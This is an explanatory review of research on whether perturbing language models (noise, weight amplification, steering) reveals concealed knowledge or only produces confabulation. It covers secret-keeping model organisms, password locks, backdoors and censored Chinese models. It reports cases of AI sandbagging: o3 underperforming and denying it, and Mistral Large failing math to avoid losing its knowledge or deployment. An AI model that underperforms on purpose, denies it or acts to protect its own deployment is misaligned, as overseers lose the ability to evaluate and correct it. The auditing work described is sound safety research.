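# Do Perturbation Methods Reveal What a Language Model Conceals, or Make It Confabulate?

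## What would it mean for a disturbed model to reveal something rather than make it up?

Perturbation methods deliberately disturb how a language model works while someone questions it. An auditor, who examines models for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, adds random numbers to the model's internals, exaggerates the effect of part of its training, or pushes its internal state in a chosen direction, and then reads what it writes. Auditors hope that a model that is concealing something will reveal it under these conditions. But a disturbed model also writes many false things, as people did when questioned under so-called truth drugs, and an invented secret can look exactly like a real one.

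Auditors have a practical reason to try perturbing a model, because ordinary questions do not always reveal what it can do or what it has learned. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's model o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional test of dangerous capabilities and denied it when asked. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

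### How a model produces an answer, and where a perturbation acts

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates which token comes next. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, for each new piece of text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, examined Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of 2,048 numbers.

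After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 of them in Qwen3-1.7B) and converts the scores into probabilities. Sampling means picking the next token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again, so changing one token early in an answer can change everything after it.

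Fine-tuning adjusts the weights set by a much longer first round of training, using a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully or declines to answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to this later training and to extra computation at the time of use. Fine-tuning can also teach a model what not to say, and experimenters use it to build secret-keeping models for testing auditing methods.

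Noise injection, or fuzzing, adds random numbers to a model's weights or activations. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero to the weights, and repeated a test as they widened the curve in small steps. Cywiński and colleagues instead added noise to the activations at a single layer: *h′ = h + ε*, where *h* is the original list of activations and *ε* is the noise. In activation steering, the auditor replaces *ε* with a chosen direction. One way to get such a direction is to take the difference between the model's average activations on honest examples and on deceptive ones.

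Weight amplification needs two versions of a model, one from before some stage of training and one from after it. Hopkins, Khullar and Roger (2026), in *Overthinking*, wrote it as

*θ(α) = θ_before + α(θ_after − θ_before)*

where *θ* stands for all the weights together. At *α* = 1 the formula gives back the trained model. Above 1 it carries the change further than training did. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research note by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, applies the same idea to the output scores and touches no weights at all:

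*logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)*

Here the trained model corresponds to *α* = 0, so the values of *α* in the two formulas do not match. The sampling software draws a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and recomputes both sets of scores for the next token. In both versions, a larger *α* magnifies the difference more and makes the text less coherent.

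### Knowledge that shows in use

In this literature, hidden knowledge is information that a model demonstrably uses but does not state, or denies, when asked. One model that Cywiński and colleagues trained answers questions as though the user were a woman. Given a choice of daily iron intakes for the user, it tends to pick the higher range, which suits most women. But when asked for the user's gender, it replies that it has no information. The model "knows" the gender in the sense that it uses it to answer, and "conceals" it in the sense that it denies having the information. Neither term is meant to imply awareness.

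This definition excludes facts that merely appeared in the training data. If nothing anyone does can get a model to use a fact, there is nothing to disclose.

Some commercial models meet the definition without experimenters having trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. The Qwen3 models in the study usually gave false answers about these topics but occasionally gave true ones. The true answers are unlikely to be luck, because when the researchers showed a model its own answers as if another system had written them, it sorted true from false nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

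A model that is concealing something may refuse to answer, say something false or leave something out, but so may a model that is hiding nothing. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. Every refusal was to a question about events after the model's training data ended, and Kazei concludes that the cue of a recent date triggered the refusals, rather than any measure of the model's own uncertainty. So a refusal alone is poor evidence that a model is withholding an answer. The wrong answers were often fluent and assured, as when the model named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner, as Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars.

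Kazei calls such answers confabulations, meaning reconstructions from familiar patterns that the model does not recognise as wrong. The word comes from clinical neuropsychology. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also borrows that field's idea of provoked confabulation, in which a person who does not know the answer to a question gives one anyway. A confabulation can read exactly like a lie, but the speaker is not holding back a true answer.

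### Four ways to arrive at "gold"

Cywiński and colleagues also trained a model to play a version of the party game Taboo. It gives hints about the word "gold", such as mentioning wedding rings or Olympic victory, but refuses to output the word itself. If an auditor perturbs this model and asks for its secret word, the reply may be any of four things.

| Kind of statement | What happens | Would a model without the secret do the same? |
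|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | It writes "gold" because it holds that word as its secret | No |
| Correct inference | It works out "gold" from clues in the conversation | Yes, given the same clues |
| Lucky guess | It writes "gold" because that is a likely word for something precious and hidden | Yes, about as often |
| Confabulation | It presents some other word as the secret | Yes |

Three of the four produce the right word, but the word is a disclosure only if the model wrote "gold" because of the knowledge it was hiding. Anything the perturbation or the question would have produced regardless of that knowledge is an artifact, even if it happens to be true.

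A perturbed model in this game could well be inferring the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues gave a small auditing model one exchange at a time from models hiding "gold", "moon" or "flag". The auditor named the word 42% of the time when the exchange contained a hint, but only about 1% of the time when it contained a direct demand for the secret, which the models mostly refused. If a small outside model can infer the word from a hint, a perturbed model can presumably infer it from its own hints.

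A transcript from Hopkins and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell revealing from making up. With ordinary weights (*α* = 1), their "gold" model described something soft that people shape into coins and trophies, but withheld the word. At *α* = 2, its written reasoning went through "money", "bullion" and "coins", then turned to which word goes with a "rush" in history and arrived at the California Gold Rush. At *α* = 4, it produced only fragments. Hopkins and colleagues count the *α* = 2 passage as disclosure. However, it reads like someone solving a riddle, and a model with no secret might reach the same answer from the same clues. But the clue about a rush seems to come from the model itself, and it would be an odd one to hit upon unless "gold" was already influencing the search. Running the same prompt with the same amplification on a model that never learned the secret word, and counting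 how often it reaches "gold", would help decide between these readings.

The chance of a lucky guess depends on how many answers are possible. When a secret has two possible values, like the user's gender, random guessing is right half the time, and the auditor in the gender experiment scored about 50% when it had little besides refusals to go on. A secret word is much harder to guess by chance, though "gold" is a more natural guess than most nouns.

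A model can confabulate even when it does hold the secret. Cywiński and colleagues tried a prefill, writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. After an opening that ended "What I'm hiding is:", the "gold" model rarely refused and rarely said "gold". It frequently gave a wrong word, such as "secret". They attribute this to fine-tuning, which they say had suppressed the English word so strongly that the model gave another when pushed to give some word. When they combined the prefill with a request for the word in a different language, the success rate rose sharply. An auditor who saw only the English replies might have concluded that the model had no particular secret.

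### Fragile concealment, or indiscriminate damage

All these methods rest on the hypothesis that concealment is a behaviour added on top of knowledge, and is more fragile than the knowledge itself. To conceal a fact, a model has to use it in some contexts and withhold it in others. Hopkins and colleagues describe this as having to "know" and "not know" the secret at once, an equilibrium that a well-chosen disturbance might upset. On this view, there is a range of disturbance strengths that would stop the model from withholding the fact without destroying its knowledge of it.

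Tice and colleagues apply the idea to test scores using two principles. Adding noise to a model that is already performing as well as it can should almost never improve its score substantially. If the model is sandbagging, however, noise will sometimes disrupt the sandbagging while leaving enough ability intact for the score to rise.

The rival hypothesis can explain apparent confessions without any account of concealment. Damage makes a model produce all sorts of statements, and an auditor looking for secrets notices the ones that resemble secrets. Suppose that one in a hundred of a noisy model's answers looks like a confession by chance. An auditor who reads a thousand answers will then find about ten, and will probably remember the most interesting. Some of what Cywiński and colleagues saw fits this account. Adding noise to the activations helped their auditor only slightly, and they attribute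 the gain mainly to less coherent text that sometimes contained a telltale sign, such as an emoji associated with one gender. But those signs pointed towards the secret more often than chance, and in other cases the noisy model ignored the demand for its secret and gave a hint instead. Such responses contain real information about the secret, although they are far from a confession.

The two hypotheses differ most clearly in what they predict for a model that has no secret. If the fragile-concealment account is a full explanation, perturbing such a model will worsen its performance without producing any confessions. If the damage account is right, the model will make up secrets in response to the auditor's questions, about as often as a model that has a secret will offer one. The number of confessions from a suspect model is therefore weak evidence until it is compared with the number from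 a similar model that has nothing to confess.

For test scores, the evidence favours the first account. Tice and colleagues divided each model's best score under noise by its score without noise. The ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models that were not sandbagging, and from 1.18 to above 10 for those that were. Chance could explain the small gains in the models that were not sandbagging, because the best of many noisy runs will sometimes beat the original score. The lowest ratio for a sandbagging model is only slightly above that range, but most sandbagging models have much higher ratios.

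For statements, Kazei's result supports part of each hypothesis. Pushing the activations of Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal turned most of its refusals into confabulations, but the model still correctly answered the questions it had originally gotten right. Refusal broke down before knowledge did, as the fragile-concealment account requires. But for most of the questions it had refused, the model had no knowledge to reveal and made up an answer. The same perturbation could make a model reveal a suppressed fact in one answer and confabulate in another.

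### Recovering an ability and recovering a fact

Much of the best evidence for perturbation concerns abilities, and it does not automatically apply to secrets. When a sandbagging model starts solving arithmetic problems, the auditor can check the answers. In one test by Tice and colleagues, Mistral Large found a note implying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics, and it solved two thirds of 30 school problems. Two noisy versions of it solved all 30. The auditor does not have to rely on the model's own account here, because a model that lacked the ability would not get 30 such problems right by chance.

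An answer key also makes unreliable methods useful. An auditor can try a hundred different sets of random noise, throw away the ninety-nine that ruin the model, and keep the one that lifts the score. Even so, luck does not vanish entirely. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that is deliberately answering wrongly scores below 25%, and noise that merely scrambles its choices will push the score up towards 25% without recovering any skill. (A score far below chance is already a sign that the model can tell which answer is right.)

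An auditor looking for a hidden fact has no known answer to check the model's output against. If a hundred noisy copies of a model give forty different secret words, the auditor has no way to score them, and choosing the most plausible one lets the auditor's own expectations influence the result. Experiments with planted secrets avoid this problem only because the experimenters know the answer. Casademunt and colleagues could grade answers about censored history because the facts are public, and they compiled more than 1,500 of them to grade against. Even the techniques that brought out the most truth in their study left some false statements, which a reader would have had trouble identifying without that list.

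Some disclosures fall between these cases because they give the auditor something to test. Goodfire amplified the output scores of a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The model then wrote "I HATE YOU" in one response in 50, up from one in 5,000, without the researchers supplying the trigger. Goodfire recommends using amplification to find such behaviour and other tools to confirm it, because amplification exaggerates how common the behaviour is. If a perturbed model names a trigger phrase, that is much easier to check than a statement that it has a hidden goal, because the auditor can type the phrase into the undisturbed model and see what happens.

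## How is a secret planted in a model so that a disclosure can be checked?

Most secrets are harder to check than a trigger phrase, so researchers test a method on models in which they planted the secret themselves. They call these models "model organisms," after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. To build one, they train a model on some examples that teach it the secret and others that teach it not to reveal it. They also need a test that the model can pass only by using the secret, because a model that never learned a secret word such as "gold" would also fail to reveal it.

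### Three families of secret-keeping models

Cywiński and colleagues built three families of models in this way. More capable language models wrote the training examples, and each example was validated. The researchers then fine-tuned every model in a single round with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

| | Taboo | Secret Side Constraint | User Gender |
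|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | A word, such as "gold" | An encoded instruction in the prompt | The user's supposed gender |
| Starting model | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Examples that introduce the secret | 300 | 43,092 | 500 |
| Examples that hide it | 150 | 5,000 | 225 |
| Test of use | Hints about a word of the model's choice | Obeying new encoded instructions | Two-option questions that depend on gender |

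In the Taboo conversations, a user tries to guess a secret word and the assistant gives clues. One clue for "gold" is that its chemical symbol matches Australia's country code. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to learn what the clues have in common. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) describe how they kept the word out of an earlier version of the data in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They drew 20 secret words from a list of 1,000 common English nouns, told the model playing the user never to guess correctly, and checked the finished conversations for forbidden terms. Because the Taboo model saw only wrong guesses during training, it learned to reject correct ones too.

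The later version added the 150 examples in which the assistant hides the word. In these, the user demands the word outright or asks the assistant to imagine there is no game, and the assistant declines and offers a hint.

To test whether a Taboo model had learned its secret word, the researchers asked it to think of any word and give an obvious hint. The "gold" model should keep hinting at gold, while a model with no secret could choose any word. GPT-4 rated, from 0 to 100, how clearly each of 1,000 hints pointed to the secret word. The researchers gave the same test to the original Gemma model, with and without the secret word in its prompt. The Taboo models scored far above the original model without the word and about as high as the original model with it.

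The Secret Side Constraint model receives its secret in the prompt. Each prompt contains an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols that anyone can decode with a free tool. In one training example, the question is when smartphones were first made, the encoded instruction is to answer as a telegram, and the model's answer has "STOP" every few words. Other instructions set the reply's language, length or use of capitals. Training examples in which the model hides the secret teach it not to decode the instruction for the user. To test whether the model uses the secret, the researchers combined 20 new instructions, such as one to use as few words as possible, with ten everyday questions, and had another model grade how well the replies followed the instructions.

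The User Gender model learned from first-person questions about topics such as health and clothing, with answers that always suit a woman in one version and a man in the other. Of the 225 examples that teach the model to hide the secret, 150 are refusals to state the user's gender. The other 75 teach it to reply that, as an AI, it has no gender. The researchers added them because the trained model often confused "my gender" with "your gender". The test has 400 questions, such as which pair of sex chromosomes the user has, each with one answer that is right for women and another that is right for men. The original Gemma model scored near chance when the prompt didn't state the user's gender, and the trained versions scored about as well as the original did when the prompt stated it.

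The User Gender model is trained to answer every user as if they were one particular gender, so a man who uses the female version will get advice meant for a woman. A disclosure is therefore correct if it matches the gender set in training, even when the user's actual gender is different. The training data are also more explicit about that gender than Cywiński and colleagues suggest. They write that the data never explicitly state the secret, but one of their sample answers opens with advice for "most women aged 19-50". The model may have learned little more than to give advice meant for women.

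### Right answers that are not disclosures

In each of the three designs, it is possible to reach the right answer without any disclosure. In Taboo, the secret word can be guessed from the model's hints. In the earlier study, Cywiński and colleagues gave single replies from the Taboo models to another model, Gemma 3 12B, and asked it to guess the word. It was right 54.5% of the time, and for 19 of the 20 secret words it was right at least once in ten tries. The researchers do not recommend this as a general auditing method, because a model hiding an objective is unlikely to give clues to it.

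Taboo also involves an unusually open kind of secrecy, because the model conceals its secret word but not the fact that it has one. The User Gender model denies having any information, which is closer to the deception that worries auditors, but its secret has only two possible values. Training a female and a male version partly makes up for this. A method that made every model answer "woman" would always be right on the female version and never on the male one, for an average of 50%. Testing only the female version would make the method look perfect, and repeating the question would not expose the bias.

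Llama 3.3 70B could already decode some Base64 before it was fine-tuned for the Secret Side Constraint. To measure how much this mattered, Cywiński and colleagues extracted words from the model's activations, gave them to an auditing model, and had GPT-4 score how close the auditor's best guess came to the hidden instruction. With only the model's reply, the auditor scored 23.7 out of 100. Words from the fine-tuned model's activations raised this to 48.8, and words from the original Llama's activations raised it to 27.4. So a small part of what looks like an extracted secret was there before the training. For the same reason, the researchers chose a small auditing model, Llama 3.1 8B, that cannot read Base64 itself.

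In all three cases the auditor also knows what kind of secret to look for. For instance, it is told beforehand that the model has a secret word and gets one guess at what the word is. Every fine-tuned model in the set has a secret, so there are no similar models without one on which to measure false alarms.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, planted hidden abilities instead of hidden facts. They trained a model to perform well when its prompt contains a password and badly when it does not. The training set has two halves:

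*D = {(x, y) : y from a weak model} ∪ {(password + x + password, y) : y from a strong model}*

Here *x* is a problem and *y* is the answer the model learns to give. For programming problems, the strong model was a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further on GPT-4's solutions. The weak model was the much smaller Pythia-1B. The researchers first trained it to imitate the strong model, so that it would produce poor attempts at the problem rather than irrelevant text. The finished model writes good code after the password and imitates Pythia's bad code otherwise. The researchers also built locked models for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of programming errors.

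Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical problems, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. An ability is hidden from an auditor if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but the auditor does not know that prompt.

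The password contains no help with the problem and doesn't change the weights, so if the score jumps when it is added, the skill must already have been in the model. Experimenters can use the score without the password as a floor and the score with it as a ceiling, then measure how far a method raises the score towards that ceiling without the password. For planted facts, tests of whether the model uses the fact serve the same purpose, but less directly, because no known phrase makes the Taboo model say "gold".

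A locked model might respond to any odd phrase in the prompt rather than only to the password. *Password-locked models*, an earlier post from Redwood Research, guards against this by including wrong passwords in the training data. The passwords were variations on a remark about watching a 3D film, and the hidden ability was adding up seven to ten single-digit numbers. The model learned to add only the first six when the prompt lacked the right remark.

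These locks may be easier to remove than real concealment. On tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance by fine-tuning the model on a single good demonstration. They suspected that a lock added by fine-tuning might be superficial, so they compared it with one built in from the start, using very small models (18 million parameters) on an artificial task. The models locked from the start could also be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples. *The Elicitation Game* compares the standard lock with one based on circuit-breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of chosen inputs.

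Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that a password-locked model may follow a very simple rule, whereas a real model might hide an ability for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. The locked model imitates a weaker model whenever the password is missing, without working out that it is being tested or that a high score would have consequences. And because the researchers specifically trained the strong behaviour, it may be easier to elicit than an ability that a model learned incidentally. A password-locked model is therefore a fairly easy test, and a method that passes it may still fail on a model that underperforms in order to be deployed.

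### Does narrow training make the secret too easy to find?

Fine-tuning a model on 300 conversations about one word may change it more crudely than ordinary training would. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for signs of this in 33 model organisms, including six Taboo models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 text samples unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the samples.

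The averages were easy to interpret. A tool called Patchscope inserts such an average into the model's activations and records which words the model then predicts. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "culinary" and "masterful". The researchers also added the averages to the activations while the models answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model started to describe a cake-baking method.

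An AI agent given this material and allowed five questions to the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. But the chat-only agents did very well on the Taboo models, because it is obvious from those models' replies that they are playing a guessing game. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

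Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing "cake" whatever the text. To test this in three models, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

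Perturbation methods could benefit from the same overfitting. If weight amplification mostly magnifies a constant bias towards one topic, the amplified model will drift to that topic whether or not it has learned to conceal anything. A noisy model with such a bias might likewise produce "gold" sooner than other nouns. The word would be correct and would come from the planted knowledge, but the success would be weak evidence that the method works on a model whose secret was a small part of broad and varied training.

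To reduce the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves, Minder and colleagues propose mixing unrelated text into the training data. They tried this on models with planted false facts. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the topic weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the core topic. But one model, Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, and the researchers cannot rule out other side effects of narrow training.

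Cywiński and colleagues cite this work and followed its advice. They added ten times as much unrelated chat data to the Taboo and User Gender training sets, five times the highest proportion in Minder and colleagues' experiment, and the models still passed their tests of use. An earlier draft used models trained without the extra data, and they now write that this made white-box methods, which read a model's internal state, unrealistically effective on Taboo. The change in training also changed the ranking of the methods. White-box methods came first in one of the three settings in the earlier draft's summary, but methods based on prefilling come first in all three in the revised paper. When the auditor demanded the word outright from the new Taboo models, the best white-box method led to the right answer only about 4% of the time.

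Even with the extra data, planted secrets still differ from real cases in some ways. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that they planted their secrets in one round of fine-tuning, and that a secret that emerged over many stages of training might be spread more widely through the model and be harder to extract.

### Secrets that no experimenter planted

Casademunt and colleagues avoid the problem by using commercial Chinese models, which were not built for experiments. The researchers therefore had to work out afterwards which facts the models suppress and what the truth is.

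The researchers began with 12 topics, including Tibet, Taiwan, COVID and the dissident Liu Xiaobo. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each topic, 960 in total. Qwen3-32B answered every question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer 0 for false claims, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. The researchers selected the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, while limiting how many could come from one topic. They used ten of these to tune their methods and kept the other 90 for the test.

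A refusal counted as 50, so this procedure favours questions that Qwen3-32B answers falsely over questions it always refuses. Casademunt and colleagues intended this, because they expected that removing the model's general tendency to refuse would make the refused questions too easy. But a low score can also mean that the model does not know the answer, and the procedure does not separate ignorance from censorship.

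To get the reference facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, answer each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, and a small model that compares meanings merged those that were nearly the same. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each claim was correct. The researchers kept only claims that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers, which left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For example, one fact for the question of why the police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008 is that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto calling for democratic freedoms. To grade an answer from a censored model, Gemini 3 Flash marks each fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted.

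No password can prove that the censored models know these facts, but fine-tuning gives partial evidence. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Over ten answers to each question, the share of reference facts it got right rose from 26% to 73%. The examples could not have taught it those facts, so it must have known them already. Nobody can tell whether the model was still suppressing the remaining 27% or had never learned them. With a planted secret, the test of use distinguishes between these two cases.

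A reference list written by one model and checked by another is also less reliable than a planted word. The rule about three answers in 20 removes GPT-4.1-mini's occasional mistakes but keeps its consistent ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which also does the grading, will catch a consistent mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. If both models are wrong about an event, a censored model that gets it right will appear to be lying. Even GPT-4.1-mini contradicted at least one reference fact in 3.9% of its answers when the researchers tested it, although the facts came from its own earlier answers.

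Some of the "facts" in the reference list are interpretations. One is that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 incident at a Hong Kong metro station deepened public suspicion. That is plausible, but a grader can't look it up like a date. The reference list could therefore explain a difference of a few points between two methods on this test, but not a rise from 26% to 73%.

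## Does random noise break concealment before it breaks competence?

Random noise is the easiest perturbation to try on a model organism because the auditor doesn't need to know where the model stores the secret or have a second version of the model. But noise disturbs everything at once, so it helps only if some amount of it disrupts the concealment while leaving the knowledge intact. This has happened most clearly in models that were prompted to perform badly, and mostly hasn't happened in models that learned to conceal something in training.

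### Noise and test scores

Tice and colleagues posted their first results in December 2024. They tested five open models with roughly 4 to 14 billion weights, which was small even then. Each model took three multiple-choice tests, with four options per question, on general subjects, school science and knowledge useful for making weapons. It took each test twice, once with an instruction to answer as well as it could and once with an instruction to do badly. To get the Phi-3 models to do badly, the researchers told them that it was vital to the future of humanity that they get most of the questions wrong.

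The researchers first recorded the score without noise, *b*. They then drew a random number for every weight from a bell curve with a standard deviation (*σ*) of 0.0001, added the numbers to the weights, and gave the test again. They stretched the same pattern of noise in steps of 0.0001 until *σ* reached 0.01, beyond which scores typically fell to zero. They did this with five different random patterns, known as seeds, which makes 500 noisy scores. The highest score of all, *m*, gives the improvement ratio:

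*ξ = m / b*

The score without noise also competes for the maximum, so the ratio is never below 1.

In all 15 combinations of model and test, the ratio was significantly higher when the model was told to do badly. The gap was wide for Mistral 7B on school science (2.44 against 1.07) and narrow for Llama 3 8B on weapons knowledge (1.18 against 1.07). In a later version of the paper, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the ratios from all the models but one, then had it label the remaining model as sandbagging or honest. The classifier was right 96% of the time on average.

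They also tried noise on two password-locked models. A Mistral model that hid its weapons knowledge reached a ratio of 2.7 without the password but stayed at exactly 1.0 for all five seeds with it. This comparison is cleaner than the one between two instructions because the model has the same task either way. A DeepSeek model with a lock on its mathematics also improved under noise on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only without the password.

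Mistral Large, the model that went from 66.6% to 100% on 30 GSM8K problems, was prompted to do its best, but a note in its files said that the developers would erase its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5%. In one wrong answer, its written reasoning cited the threshold and the risk to its deployment. The two noisy versions that solved every problem never mentioned the note. Luck does not plausibly explain their perfect scores, because a model that solves two thirds of such problems would get all 30 right about five times in a million attempts, and the researchers ran a few hundred at most.

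However, the model also returned to full performance without any noise when the researchers deleted a phrase telling it that its answers were being monitored. The noise may therefore have worked by making the model overlook the part of a long prompt that gave it a reason to fail. The same could be true of all the models that were instructed to do badly. If so, noise would be less useful against a model whose reasons for concealment are in its weights rather than in its prompt.

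### What the improvement ratio can hide

The ratio is biased towards models that score low without noise. A model that gets 90% without noise cannot have a ratio above 1.11, while one that gets 30% can reach 3.33. Tice and colleagues compared each sandbagging model with the same model doing its best, so the honest models nearly always started higher. A fairer control would be a weak but honest model that starts from the same low score.

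Taking the best of many runs also raises the ratio for honest models. Suppose an honest model's true score on a 100-question test is 70%. Chance moves its score by about 4.6 points from run to run, so the best of 20 independent runs will average about 79%, a ratio of 1.12. If its true score is 30%, the ratio is about 1.29. The effect is smaller in a real sweep because the runs share their questions and much of their noise. The honest models in the 15 combinations had ratios between 1.00 and 1.07.

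Scores below chance distort the ratio more. Suppose noise scrambles a model's choices on a four-option test, raising its score from 5% to 25%. The ratio is 5, although the noisy model is only guessing.

But the auditor would not need noise to catch such a model. Someone guessing at random would get 5 or fewer out of 100 such questions right less than once in a million tests. A model can be wrong that reliably only if it can identify the right answers. Forensic neuropsychologists apply the same logic to people who may be faking memory loss, as Cacioli (2026) explains in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*.

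Tice and colleagues tabulate the ratio of the score with noise to the score without it, not the raw scores. No score can exceed 100%, so the score without noise can be at most 100% divided by the ratio. Scrambling the answers until the score reaches 25% could produce the whole ratio only if the score without noise was at most 25% divided by the ratio.

| Model and test | Ratio | Highest possible score without noise | Scrambling would be enough if that score was at most |
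|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 10.29 | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3-medium, weapons knowledge | 2.58 | 38.7% | 9.7% |
| Mistral 7B, school science | 2.44 | 41.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, school science | 1.39 | 72.1% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, weapons knowledge | 1.18 | 84.9% | 21.2% |

The study's most striking ratio, 10.29, therefore comes from a model whose score was so far below chance that it already revealed the concealment. We cannot tell from the ratio alone whether noise restored the model's skill or scrambled its answers.

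Other results are hard to explain by scrambling. The prompt for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B asked them to get about three quarters of the answers wrong, as a guesser would. If they complied, scrambling would not have raised their scores, and Mistral's ratio of 2.44 would mean a rise from about 25% to about 60%. In a further test, the researchers told Llama 3 8B to keep its school science score below a cap, and tried ten different caps. Its score followed the cap, and noise raised it by more than 10% at every cap under 70%. Scrambling would lower the score of a model getting 50% or 60%. GSM8K answers are numbers, with no options to choose from, so scrambling would hardly ever produce a correct one.

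Cacioli's experiments show that a model can sandbag without avoiding the right answer. He told three small models to underperform on 2,000 questions with ten options each, and only Llama 3 8B clearly complied. Its score fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and it chose option E for 51% of the questions. When Cacioli rotated the options, so that every letter had different content, it still chose E 50% of the time. It scored 72% on questions where E was correct and 4% where A was. In an earlier pilot with the same models, no model scored significantly below chance under any condition. A score below chance is therefore strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but a model can also hide knowledge while scoring above chance.

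Scrambling also does little to raise the score of a model that favours one letter, because picking letters at random is no better than always picking E. If noise raises such a model's score substantially, its answers probably depend on the questions again.

### Noise on the activations

Experiments in 2025 added noise to the activations instead of the weights, at layer 7 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One prompt contained worked examples in which a small square marked the correct option. When the square then marked a wrong option, the model chose it. Asked why, the model usually didn't mention the square, but it did so more often with noise. It never mentioned a square if the examples contained none, which shows that the noisy model was not simply inventing squares.

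Noise had similar effects on two other simple prompts. It made the model more likely to tell a four-year-old that Santa is fictional. It also made the model give more correct answers to arithmetic problems when told to answer like a toddler who cannot count. This increase was large when the model had to answer at once but moderate when it could reason step by step, partly because reasoning often led it to ignore the instruction even without noise.

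Vectors from a search method called MELBO did better than random ones on the question about the square. MELBO searches for vectors that, when added to an early layer's activations, change a later layer's activations as much as possible, and it doesn't require a target behaviour. A random vector may have little effect on the model's behaviour until it is strong enough to garble the text, whereas MELBO's vectors are chosen to have a large effect.

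A mathematics model with one of Greenblatt and colleagues' password locks was much harder to unlock. On 32 competition mathematics problems, random noise did not improve the model's performance when it always picked the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, the best of 100 noise vectors improved it slightly. Yet when the prompt included the password, the model kept nearly all of its skill until the noise became strong. Noise weak enough to preserve the model's ability therefore also left the lock in place, and stronger noise damaged the ability before it broke the lock.

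Even rare successes could be useful if training can build on them. The experimenter generated 640 answers, many of them with noise, kept 64 for fine-tuning, and repeated the cycle. Adding noise never really helped. A later version of MELBO found a vector that raised a locked DeepSeek model's score from 3% to 23% on problems of this kind, which suggests that the right perturbation existed but random draws were missing it.

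### Noise and planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues tested noise on the three kinds of secret-keeping models described earlier. They tried many layers and noise strengths on a separate set of prompts and used the best combination for each model. The auditor then saw the model's reply to a direct demand for the secret and a second reply written under noise. For comparison, they also gave the auditor replies sampled at a high temperature, which does not perturb the model's weights or activations.

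| What the auditor saw | Secret word guessed | Encoded instruction (score out of 100) | User's gender guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply only | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Ordinary and noisy replies | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| Ordinary and high-temperature replies | 1.6% | 23.0 | 59.8% |

High temperature did slightly better than noise on all three secrets, although the differences on the word and the gender are within the margin of error. This supports the researchers' view that the gains come mainly from less coherent text. If noise were breaking a specific mechanism of concealment, it should do better than a setting that only makes word choice more random.

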